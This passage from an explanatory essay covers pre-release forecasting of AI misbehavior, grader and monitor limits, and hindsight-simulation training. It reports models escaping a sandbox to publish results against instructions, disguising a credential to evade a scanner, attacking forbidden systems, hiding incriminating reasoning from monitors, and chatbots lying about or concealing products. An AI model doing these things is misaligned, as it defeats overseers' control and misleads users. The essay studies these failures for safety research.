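The simulation was good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time across all tracked categories. In the categories that the challenging prompts also cover, it was correct 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

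The comparison with challenging prompts rests on only 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the prompts 7. Three of the prompts' six misses concern extremist content. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts could not show a change in either direction. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the prompts seven. Counting only large changes also makes the simulation look better, because a developer reading a forecast before release doesn't know which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 cases, large and small, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16.

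Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and measured rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts for three releases. Some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times more common than others, so any forecast that reflects those differences will correlate strongly with the results. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the paper's figures is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The typical error is more informative than the correlation. OpenAI gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7.

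### Losing to a forecast of no change

The researchers' main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the forecast of no change, and the results did not support it. They scored both methods with a version of the logarithmic rule and averaged the scores over all sampled replies. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to the simulation about two times in three.

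The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results from Williams and colleagues, as incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 rate, used as the forecast of no change | Simulation's forecast | Measured GPT-5.4 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
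| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted nearly all of the increase. But it badly underestimated the rate of fabricated facts, which are claims that a model presents as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. The loss in accuracy from this error was slightly larger than the gain from predicting the increase in lying about tools.

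The largest relative error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted it would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method at present.

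A forecast of no change is hard to beat when little changes. In the nine categories where the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was closer to the actual rate than that forecast in only three. In the eleven where the rate changed more, the simulation was closer in eight. It therefore seems most useful for warning of large changes, though some of its warnings will be false.

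The simulation did better against the challenging prompts, beating their estimates in six of nine categories (p = 0.047).

The audit for new kinds of misbehavior has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that auditing a simulation of that release would have revealed the problem in advance. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur more often than about 3 times in 100,000 replies, and their audit of real conversations found none. They chose this threshold because a behavior that common should appear about 20 times in their 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. But the calculation assumes that the audit detects any behavior that appears at least 10 times, and detecting one fairly common behavior is weak evidence for that. Much rarer failures may not appear in the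 sample at all.

### Forecasts revised after the release

The researchers first registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, in a public filing that fixed the predictions and the statistical tests. They describe this as before the release, but the model seems to have been released on March 5. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, has that date, and the period for measuring outcomes, which was meant to start seven days after launch, started on March 12. The one-day difference probably doesn't matter, since nobody had measured any outcomes yet.

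A more important change came after the release, when the researchers made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20. They first looked at the outcomes on April 21, so they made the forecasts in the main results without knowing the outcomes. But these forecasts used a method that OpenAI was still improving weeks after people had started using the model, and they came too late to inform the decision to release it.

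The March forecasts did not clearly beat the forecast of no change (p = 0.64) or the challenging-prompts forecast (p = 0.13). For the April forecasts, the p-values were 0.20 and 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes. A programming error had weakened the challenging-prompts forecast, and a copying error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the forecast of no change look much worse than it was. After both corrections, the final p-values were 0.66 and 0.047. The researchers describe this history in an appendix and caution against treating the 0.047 as confirmation. OpenAI's shorter account describes the forecasts only as "pre-registered".

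The revised method did not improve every forecast. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4, it predicted that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. The revised method predicted 36.5, and the measured rate was 63.4. If OpenAI graded harassment the same way throughout, the original forecast was closer.

### Where the errors came from

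A forecast could fail because people started having different conversations once GPT-5.4 arrived, or because GPT-5.4 behaves differently in the simulation than in the real product. To separate these causes, the researchers ran a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 continued real GPT-5.4 conversations. Because these conversations took place after the release, any remaining gap between simulated and measured rates had to come from the simulated environment or from chance.

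If A is the rate when GPT-5.4 continues old GPT-5.2 conversations, B is the rate when it continues its own, and C is the rate measured in real use, then

A/C = (A/B) × (B/C).

A/C is the forecast's error, A/B is the part due to using old conversations, and B/C is the part due to the environment. The two parts can cancel. If old conversations double the rate and the environment halves it, the forecast will be right by accident.

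Most of the large errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from what serves real users, and they say they have since fixed this. The choice of conversations also matters, because rates of misbehavior often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks. The researchers think using only the most recent conversations would probably help.

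Fixing the method has made some earlier forecasts impossible to check. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast 56 harassing replies per 100,000. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) said the method had changed too much for the company to validate the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. The newer card forecasts 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, but finds no significant difference in harassment between it and GPT-5.5. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from the new method. OpenAI says it will prioritize validation in future cards. It could keep each old method working until it has checked the forecasts made with it.

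Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they use tools. An unreleased model that could edit real files and send real requests might cause the harm the forecast is meant to anticipate, so the researchers had another model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, showing a third model a real session and a simulated one and asking it to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

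OpenAI has since used the method on its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks in which a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replies for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. OpenAI found a similar gap in flagged replies after removing the tasks in which either model voiced suspicion of a test. This makes test awareness a less likely explanation for the gap, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

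### When one grader marks both sides

Agreement between a forecast and a measured rate is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same grader produced both numbers and may have made the same errors in each. Suppose 20 of every 100,000 replies contain a certain kind of lie, both in the simulation and after release. If the grader catches 10 of them and wrongly flags 30 honest replies each time, it will report 40 per 100,000 in both cases. The forecast will match the measured rate, but both will be twice the true rate, and three quarters of the flagged replies will be honest.

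Suppose the next model lies in 60 replies per 100,000 but hides it better, so the grader still catches only 10. With the same 30 false alarms, the grader flags 40 replies per 100,000 both before and after release. The forecast of no change appears correct even though lying has tripled. Collecting more conversations would give a more precise estimate of the flag rate but would not reveal the increase in lying.

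Something like this could happen with real models. The graders look for dishonesty in the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Williams and colleagues recognize that this works only while the chain of thought shows what the model intends. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there.

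There are also signs of false alarms. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI suspected that removing identifying details from conversations was causing its grader to flag facts as fabricated when they were not. The GPT-5.6 card reports that the grader has lower precision for this category, meaning that more of its flags are wrong. The simulation did worse than the forecast of no change, and fabricated facts contributed more to that result than any other category. Grader mistakes may therefore explain part of that result, and possibly some of the simulation's successes.

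Human labels can reduce this dependence. OpenAI tested the monitor it uses for coding agents on 21 real sessions that its staff had labeled as serious misbehavior, running it ten times on each. The monitor rated these sessions as serious 97.6% of the time and 63 borderline sessions as serious 69% of the time. But staff had already found all of these cases, so the test provides little evidence about misbehavior that both people and monitors miss. OpenAI also removed the description of each kind of misbehavior from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a kind that nobody had anticipated. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious, though it rated 95% of them at the next level down or higher.

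A stronger check would have people label random replies from before and after the release without knowing the grader's decisions. The sample would need to include replies the grader passed, and at these rates people might read thousands to find a single miss.

Even a perfect grader would measure the model's behavior rather than the harm it causes. In the shop example, OpenAI would be predicting how often the agent writes code that resends a charge, not how many customers pay twice. The forecasts in the GPT-5.5 card also leave out OpenAI's other safeguards, which may block a bad reply before anyone sees it. Deployment simulation ends with the reply, so it can't show what the user does next.

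### A version for outside auditors

Most of this work depends on private conversations that only OpenAI can read. To find out whether outsiders could make similar forecasts, the researchers repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply for 100,000 of the conversations.

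The forecasts missed the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, which was worse than the 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They were still informative, correctly identifying which of two models would behave better in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined where such forecasts fail. They added two more models, so their figures differ somewhat from the paper's. For six categories related to agentic work, such as claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. This is unsurprising because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages. An auditor can learn little from such short conversations about how a coding agent will behave over several hours.

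Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. They warn that the judge may have been "marking its own homework" and favoring other OpenAI models. A different judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

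An auditor with WildChat can therefore make a rough forecast for ordinary chat, but checking it requires real conversations from after the release, which only the developer has. OpenAI could let an outside body register forecasts, then run that body's grader on the private data and return only the totals.

### Failures in a model that kept trying

Deployment simulation assumes that new conversations will resemble old ones. This assumption is weakest when a model can do something its predecessors could not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes such a case. The company had built a model to work on hard problems for very long periods without help, and gave a limited group of its staff monitored access. The model then misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not revealed.

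Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. During one exercise, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the exercise's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then published the results. In another case, it disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognize it, and it openly stated this purpose to the user and in its reasoning.

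A simulation built from old conversations would probably have missed the first failure. The older models had given up early, so their records contained few situations in which a model had been trying for an hour. Grading one reply at a time would have made the second failure harder to see, because each step could look acceptable by itself.

OpenAI suspended access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, which the model had done poorly. It added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it to alert the user, and it made the model's actions easier for users to see.

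Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It gives no figures, and the model did not necessarily attempt the same thing in each replay. More importantly, the replays came from the kind of failure that had prompted the safeguards. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access. This evidence is more independent, but it covers a short period and relies on the new monitor to detect any problem.

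A later example shows that fixing one failure may reveal little about the next. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test around very difficult hacking exercises. It placed a second copy of the answer on a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. According to the Astra card, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra different simulated exercises, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, Astra still did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the exercises might be simulated, and the institute is still studying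 whether this affected its behavior.

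## Showing raters simulated consequences before they judge

OpenAI's method stops simulating at the model's reply, but Kaiqu Liang and colleagues at Princeton University also simulate what happens afterward. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a language model simulates what the user decides and how the decision turns out, and a rater sees the result before judging the reply. They first described the method in 2025 in *RLHS*, which the Association for Computational Linguistics published in July 2026.

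The method spares developers the wait for real outcomes and spares users the harm. In exchange, the rater judges by events that never happened, so a great deal depends on how well a model can imagine them. (The similarly named method in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) fine-tunes a model on past outputs paired with written feedback, and simulates no consequences.)

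### A false claim about a television

In the main experiment, a customer shops for a product that must have a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The store offers three televisions. Its chatbot can read their specifications, but the customer has to ask. In one test conversation, none of the three had 8K resolution, but a chatbot trained on ordinary feedback told the customer that two of them did.

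If the customer believes this, buys one of the two and rates the conversation before the television arrives, the rating will probably be high, because the customer seems to have found what they wanted. A chatbot that admitted the store had no 8K televisions would have left the customer with nothing, and might well have received a lower rating. Training on such ratings therefore favors the false claim. These ratings are *foresight feedback*, which depends on the rater's prediction of the consequences, and here that prediction came from the chatbot.

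With *hindsight feedback*, the rater learns that the television isn't 8K before giving a rating, which makes the false claim the worse of the two answers. A chatbot the researchers trained this way told the customer that none of the televisions met the requirement.

The researchers calculate a *true utility* to measure how well customers really do. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one whose purchase lacks the required feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. Someone who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

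### From conversation to training

Each training example begins with a simulated customer consulting the chatbot. The customer then reasons in writing and chooses one of the three products or none. Next, a *world model* predicts the result of this choice, namely whether the purchase meets the customer's requirement. Finally, a rater who has seen this outcome picks which of two stores gave better service. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, played the customer, the world model and the rater. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each task, set aside 1,000 for validation and used the rest to train two much smaller chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

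They tried two main training algorithms. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) carries out the usual last step of RLHF. The chatbot keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score, and pays a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) is one of the methods that skip the reward model. For each comparison between a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, it reduces the loss

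−log σ(β[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]).

Here π is an answer's probability under the chatbot in training, π₀ is its probability under the original chatbot, β controls how far the chatbot in training may move from the original, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^−x). The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely, and the rejected answer less likely, than under the original chatbot.

The simulated consequences affect training only by changing which answer the rater prefers. Neither algorithm uses them directly, so a developer could add hindsight simulation to an existing RLHF system without changing how it updates the model.

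### Two values for one conversation

The theory in *RLHS* separates two things that a conversation changes. Let s be the state of the world after the conversation, including what the televisions can really do, and let z be the customer's state of mind, which determines what they do next. EU(s, z) is the utility they can expect if they act on z when the world is in state s. Then

foresight value = the average of EU(s, z) over the customer's beliefs about s,

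hindsight value = the average of EU(s, z) over the world model's beliefs about s.

The customer's beliefs affect both values, because believing a false claim leads to a real purchase. But they also determine how good that purchase looks in the foresight value, which gives the chatbot an incentive to create false hopes.

Suppose the false claim leaves the customer 95% sure that the television is 8K, which would make it the cheapest suitable one. The claim's foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90, compared with 0 for the truthful answer that sends the customer away. If the world model assigns only a 20% chance that the television is 8K, the false claim's hindsight value is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60, so the truthful answer scores higher. The same holds for any chance below 50%, so in this case the simulation can be quite inaccurate and still reward honesty.

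How much the rater learns also matters. With *partial hindsight*, the rater learns only part of the outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought is 8K. *Oracle hindsight* gives the rater all the information, including facts about the products the customer didn't buy. Partial hindsight is closer to real life, since customers rarely investigate televisions they didn't buy.

Partial hindsight also leaves room for a different kind of deception. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. One model with them cost $950 and another cost $770. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight named only the $950 machine and said no other met the requirement. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks, so a rater with partial hindsight would have seen nothing wrong. The researchers present this as a failure of their method and acknowledge that partial hindsight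 may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices.

### How far ahead to simulate

Buying a television has one obvious consequence, but the consequences of other advice may take many steps to unfold. The theory therefore adds up rewards over time and multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A simulation has to stop somewhere. If it stops after N steps, its estimate of the difference in utility between two chatbots can be wrong by at most

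γ^(N+1)(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards at any step. At each omitted step the two chatbots' rewards can differ by no more than r_max − r_min, and the discounts on all the omitted steps add up to γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is about 6.3 at N = 10 and 0.09 at N = 50. Suppose a rater who saw every consequence would find a difference of 1 between two answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that rater would prefer the better answer 73% of the time. The theory guarantees that a rater who sees 50 steps will prefer it between 71% and 75% of the time, but a rater who sees only 10 steps could prefer it anywhere from 0.5% to 99.9% of the time. The required length also depends heavily on how much the distant future counts. With γ = 0.99, the bound at N = 50 is about 120, and a simulation would need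 roughly 760 steps to bring it down to 0.09.

This bound covers only the error from stopping a simulation early. An endless simulation in which every television is 8K has no truncation error, but it would still lead raters to reward the false claim. Extending a simulation can also make it less accurate. If a simulator gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 60% chance of getting all of 10 steps right and an 8% chance for 50.

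### Errors that nobody has to distort

The researchers also argue that even an inaccurate world model can provide useful feedback. They propose keeping the chatbot's conversation out of the world model's prompt, so that the chatbot's words cannot affect the world model's mistakes and the chatbot "has no incentive to distort them".

This is right about persuasion, because a chatbot's false claim that a television is 8K can convince a customer but has no effect on a world model that never receives it. However, the chatbot can still benefit from errors the world model already makes. Suppose the world model gives every television of one brand a 60% chance of being 8K, although none of them is. Recommending that brand then has a hindsight value of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, which is better than truthfully sending the customer away. Training would push the chatbot toward recommending the brand to everyone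 who wants 8K, without changing the world model's estimates.

The separation is also incomplete. The simulated customer has to read the conversation to decide, and the rater considers both the conversation and the outcome. A chatbot could learn phrases that work unusually well on a simulated customer, or a friendly manner that makes the rater more forgiving of a bad purchase.

Experiments with simulated users suggest that this is a practical problem. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trains agents to carry out tasks for users and compares two temperature settings for the model that plays the user. At the lower temperature, which makes the model's replies less varied, the agent earned higher rewards and reached them sooner, but it became less competent at the tasks because it had adapted to the simulator's peculiarities. Making the simulated user more varied reduced the problem. According to *From Static Context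 to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), one such peculiarity is that simulated users may agree with a model's mistakes, so the model can win approval without completing the task. The paper's remedy is to train the simulator to behave more like real users.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* treats exploiting a simulator and exploiting a reward model as the same mathematical problem. In both cases, training pushes toward whatever the simulator or reward model overrates, so a simulator that is accurate on average may fail on exactly the replies that training favors. The 2026 paper proposes training the simulator against an adversary that looks for the errors a policy could gain most from exploiting. A developer who uses hindsight simulation could do something similar by checking the world model on the products that the trained chatbot recommends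 most often.

### Better purchases, lower ratings

In the shopping experiment, PPO training on immediate ratings produced a Llama-2-7B model that earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 but left its customers with an average true utility of −0.71. Buying nothing would have given them a utility of 0. Training with partial hindsight raised true utility to +0.18 and lowered the average rating to 0.41.

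The researchers also replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the chatbot's own model, which is a tenth of the size and simulated outcomes less accurately. True utility was still +0.12. This supports their claim that the method tolerates some simulator error, at least in a task where the simulator mostly has to compare a purchase with a list of features.

Training with DPO produced the same pattern, with a true utility of −0.51 after immediate feedback and +0.18 after partial hindsight. Immediate feedback did more harm under PPO, possibly because PPO lets the chatbot keep producing new answers and find ones that the reward model overrates. Results were similar when the researchers had Llama-3-8B recommend restaurants and online courses.

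A second paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined how immediate feedback had changed the same models. The researchers varied the information the chatbot had about the cheapest product in each scenario. When the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, Llama-3-8B claimed it had the feature 11.8% of the time before training on feedback and 67.9% afterwards. When the specifications didn't mention the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate what the model treated as true. They concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the facts, but not much more confused about them.

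Training on immediate feedback also made *paltering* more harmful. Paltering is misleading someone with literally true statements, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. In a statistical model that accounted for three other kinds of misleading language, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 in customers' utility before training and 0.89 afterwards. The study did not test hindsight training. A rater with partial hindsight would probably catch a false claim about the product a customer bought, but could miss a misleading omission about a cheaper one, as in the dishwasher conversation.

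### Two hundred shoppers

The results so far come from simulated customers, but *RLHS* also recruited 200 people online and gave each of them one of ten shopping scenarios. It randomly assigned participants to a version of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. Participants asked about features and prices, received pre-generated replies, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, and then buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The study measured how often people regretted their decisions, called the regret rate.

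| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served people better. First ratings were correlated with true utility among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other chatbot.

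The differences after the outcome are large, and the researchers report a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁸ for true utility. But the groups of about 100 people shared only ten scenarios and their prepared replies, so the result is less certain for other products and conversations than the p-value suggests. The participants also weren't spending their own money, which may have made them more willing to trust the chatbot.

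The researchers then tested whether the effects extended beyond shopping. They gave Llama-3-8B several standard tests of truthfulness and privacy, without training it further. The table shows some results from two collections of tests, TrustLLM and HaluEval.

| Test | Original model | After immediate feedback | After hindsight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding or detecting invented content (TrustLLM average) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
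| Changing answers to suit the user's preferences (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| Refusing requests for private information | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Detecting invented answers to questions (HaluEval) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Detecting invented content in summaries (HaluEval) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

Hindsight training did best on all five, but some of its gains over the original model, such as the increase from 0.57 to 0.58, are too small to mean much. The losses after immediate feedback may be more important, because they suggest that rewarding a model for pleasing shoppers can also make it slightly less reliable on questions unrelated to shopping.

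### What the shopping test leaves out

Meta released Llama-2-7B in 2023 and Llama-3-8B in 2024, and both are much smaller than current commercial models. A more capable chatbot might find subtler ways to mislead its customers, but a more capable world model might also simulate consequences better. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

The shopping task is also unusually easy to simulate, because the researchers wrote the product descriptions and nearly everything that matters follows from them. The online shop's payment change would have been harder to simulate, because the simulation would have had to include the lost reply, which nobody at the shop had anticipated. If the simulation had omitted it, the engineer would have seen a reassuring outcome and might have become even more confident in her approval.

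The consequence of each purchase comes one step later, so the experiments barely test the theory about longer horizons. The researchers acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not capture multi-stage processes, and they suggest simulations that adapt as events unfold.

They also used a model to rate the training conversations. To check it, they had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of conversations, and the model agreed with the majority on all ten. That is encouraging, but a rater that agreed with people only 90% of the time would still have about a one-in-three chance of matching all ten.

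A single simulated outcome can also mislead a rater when results depend on chance. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a fixed fact, but sound medical advice may help nine patients in ten. If the simulation shows the tenth, the rater may wrongly reject the advice, since people tend to judge decisions by their results even when they know the odds. The hindsight value is an average over possible outcomes, so these unlucky cases would balance out if raters scored each outcome in proportion to its utility.

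But raters in these experiments only say which of two answers is better, not by how much. Suppose one answer always gives a utility of 0.5. Another gives 1 in 99 cases out of 100 and −100 in the other, so its average is −0.01. A rater who sees one simulated outcome of each will prefer the dangerous answer 99% of the time. Showing the rater many outcomes for each answer, with a count of how often each occurred, would help with both problems but would take more simulations and more of the rater's time.

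### Simulating weeks and societies

Several research groups have tried longer simulations. *CollabLLM* (2025) extends them by a few conversational turns. It rewards a reply according to how well the simulated conversation that follows serves the user's goal, so a model can be rewarded for a reply that helps the user only later.

In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulate how advice might affect a whole society. A model lists events that could follow from an answer, then events that could follow from those, and labels each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high. It identifies groups that the most important events would affect and describes their likely concerns. The model that gave the advice uses these concerns to rewrite its answer. The researchers can use DPO to train it to give answers like the rewritten ones, so that they don't need to run the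 simulation for every new question.

The researchers compared a 13-billion-parameter model's rewritten answers with answers produced by several models debating each other. On a set of mostly short, direct harmful requests, GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the rewritten answers in 92% of cases and the debate answers in 2%. On a set that included long stories designed to disguise harmful requests, the figures were 54% and 25%. These scores measure whether an answer looks safer to another model, and the researchers did not test what happened when anyone followed the advice.

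Sun and colleagues also tried a historical case. They asked for help with software that would detect an emissions test and temporarily reduce a car's pollution, as Volkswagen's software had done. The model first gave instructions, but advised against the plan after the simulation predicted an official investigation and public outcry. The researchers had removed names and dates to stop the model from recalling the scandal. But a model could easily recognize such a distinctive plan, so the case is weak evidence that the simulator can predict something new.

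The simulator also lacks realistic probabilities for moving from one event to the next. Of the errors the researchers observed in simulated sequences, 71.6% were causal, meaning that one event did not plausibly lead to the next. These errors are especially troublesome here because the feedback is useful only if the advice would really cause the harm.

Harm can also build up through repeated use, even if each reply seems acceptable. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates children, teenagers and young adults who talk to an AI companion for 30 days. One part of the system creates each day's events, another updates the user's psychological state, and a judge scores the companion's safety from 0 to 4 and traces later problems back to earlier conversations. The researchers ran 432 simulations with six models to evaluate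 the companions, but did not train any on the results.

By the last day, many companions' average scores had fallen below their first-day scores. Only 37.5% of the simulations with MiniMax-M2.5 kept an average at or above the first day's level, compared with 55.6% of those with GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate safety and that an evaluation needs about 20 simulated days. But part of the decline may come from the way they measured it. A companion that scores the maximum of 4 on the first day cannot improve, and a single lower score later puts its average below the starting level for good. The simulated users' psychological development also comes from a model, so the 20-day figure may not apply to real children.

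### Simulated people and real people

A simulation might look realistic to researchers and still train an assistant badly. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of the same small assistant in conversation with different simulated users, keeping the judges and the training method the same. One simulator was an ordinary language model instructed to play a user. Another had learned from what real people wrote in WildChat, the public collection of conversations that OpenAI's researchers also used. Then 283 people compared the resulting assistants.

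The assistant trained with the role-playing model earned higher rewards in training, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator to the untrained one 58% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing model 57% of the time. In automated tests, the two trained assistants differed most in creative writing, role-playing and editing, where success depends heavily on what the user wants. They did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding.

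*RLHS* expresses the hope that hindsight simulation will improve as world models become more powerful. In experiments by Suh and colleagues, greater capability seems to have helped only when the simulator had learned from real users. Enlarging the role-playing simulator brought no clear benefit, but enlarging the WildChat simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate of the assistant trained with it against an untrained one from 68% to 75% on a benchmark of real user requests. These simulators predict what a person will say next, though, and predicting how a purchase or a career change will turn out may require different data.

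Some of that data could come from people who have acted on a model's advice. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a browser extension that asks users to rate a chatbot's answer immediately and again after a related event. For example, if someone asks for travel ideas and later receives a booking confirmation by email, the extension asks whether the conversation influenced their decision and whether they would now rate the answer differently.

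Eight people used BITE for two weeks, and it recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which had a follow-up rating. The first and second ratings differed most on trust and relevance, and most of the changes in trust were downward. Participants attributed the changes to factors such as checking other sources and reconsidering their options, rather than to the passage of time. The change in trust was barely significant (p = 0.045), the group was very small, and the study measured several other qualities, so the result needs repeating. A related event also doesn't prove that someone followed the chatbot's advice. A larger study could test hindsight simulation on new cases by having a model predict people's second ratings and comparing the predictions with the ratings they later gave.

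Some agents get real feedback within seconds, so developers can skip simulating consequences. In *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model scores the same recorded action twice, once with only the information available at the time and once with the result as well. In one example, the action is an attempt to take an apple from a cabinet, and the result is a message from the environment that the agent has picked it up. In *Prospective Hindsight* (2026), the agent first predicts whether its action will succeed, and training gives a different weight to cases where the prediction was wrong.

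## Turning safety claims into forecasts that resolve

In hindsight simulation, a model invents the consequences before the real ones are known. Forecasting researchers instead wait for real events and score predictions against them. The claim "this agent is safe to deploy" is as hard to score as the engineer's note about "trouble", so an overseer has to turn it into questions that *resolve*, meaning that a rule written in advance determines whether the answer to each is yes or no.

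### Three questions about one agent

Suppose the online shop wants to let its AI agent release payment changes without waiting for approval. The engineer says the agent is safe to deploy, but a colleague disagrees. The shop asks both of them to estimate the probability of a "yes" on each of three questions, all covering November 1, 2026 to January 31, 2027.

| Question | Source | Rule |
|---|---|---|
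| Will the agent's changes overcharge customers by more than $5,000 in total? | The bank's settlement file, as it stands on February 28 | An accountant adds up every overcharge that a change by the agent caused, including any the shop refunded |
| Will the agent log in to a system outside its written list of permissions? | Access logs that the agent cannot edit | One successful login means yes, and blocked attempts don't count |
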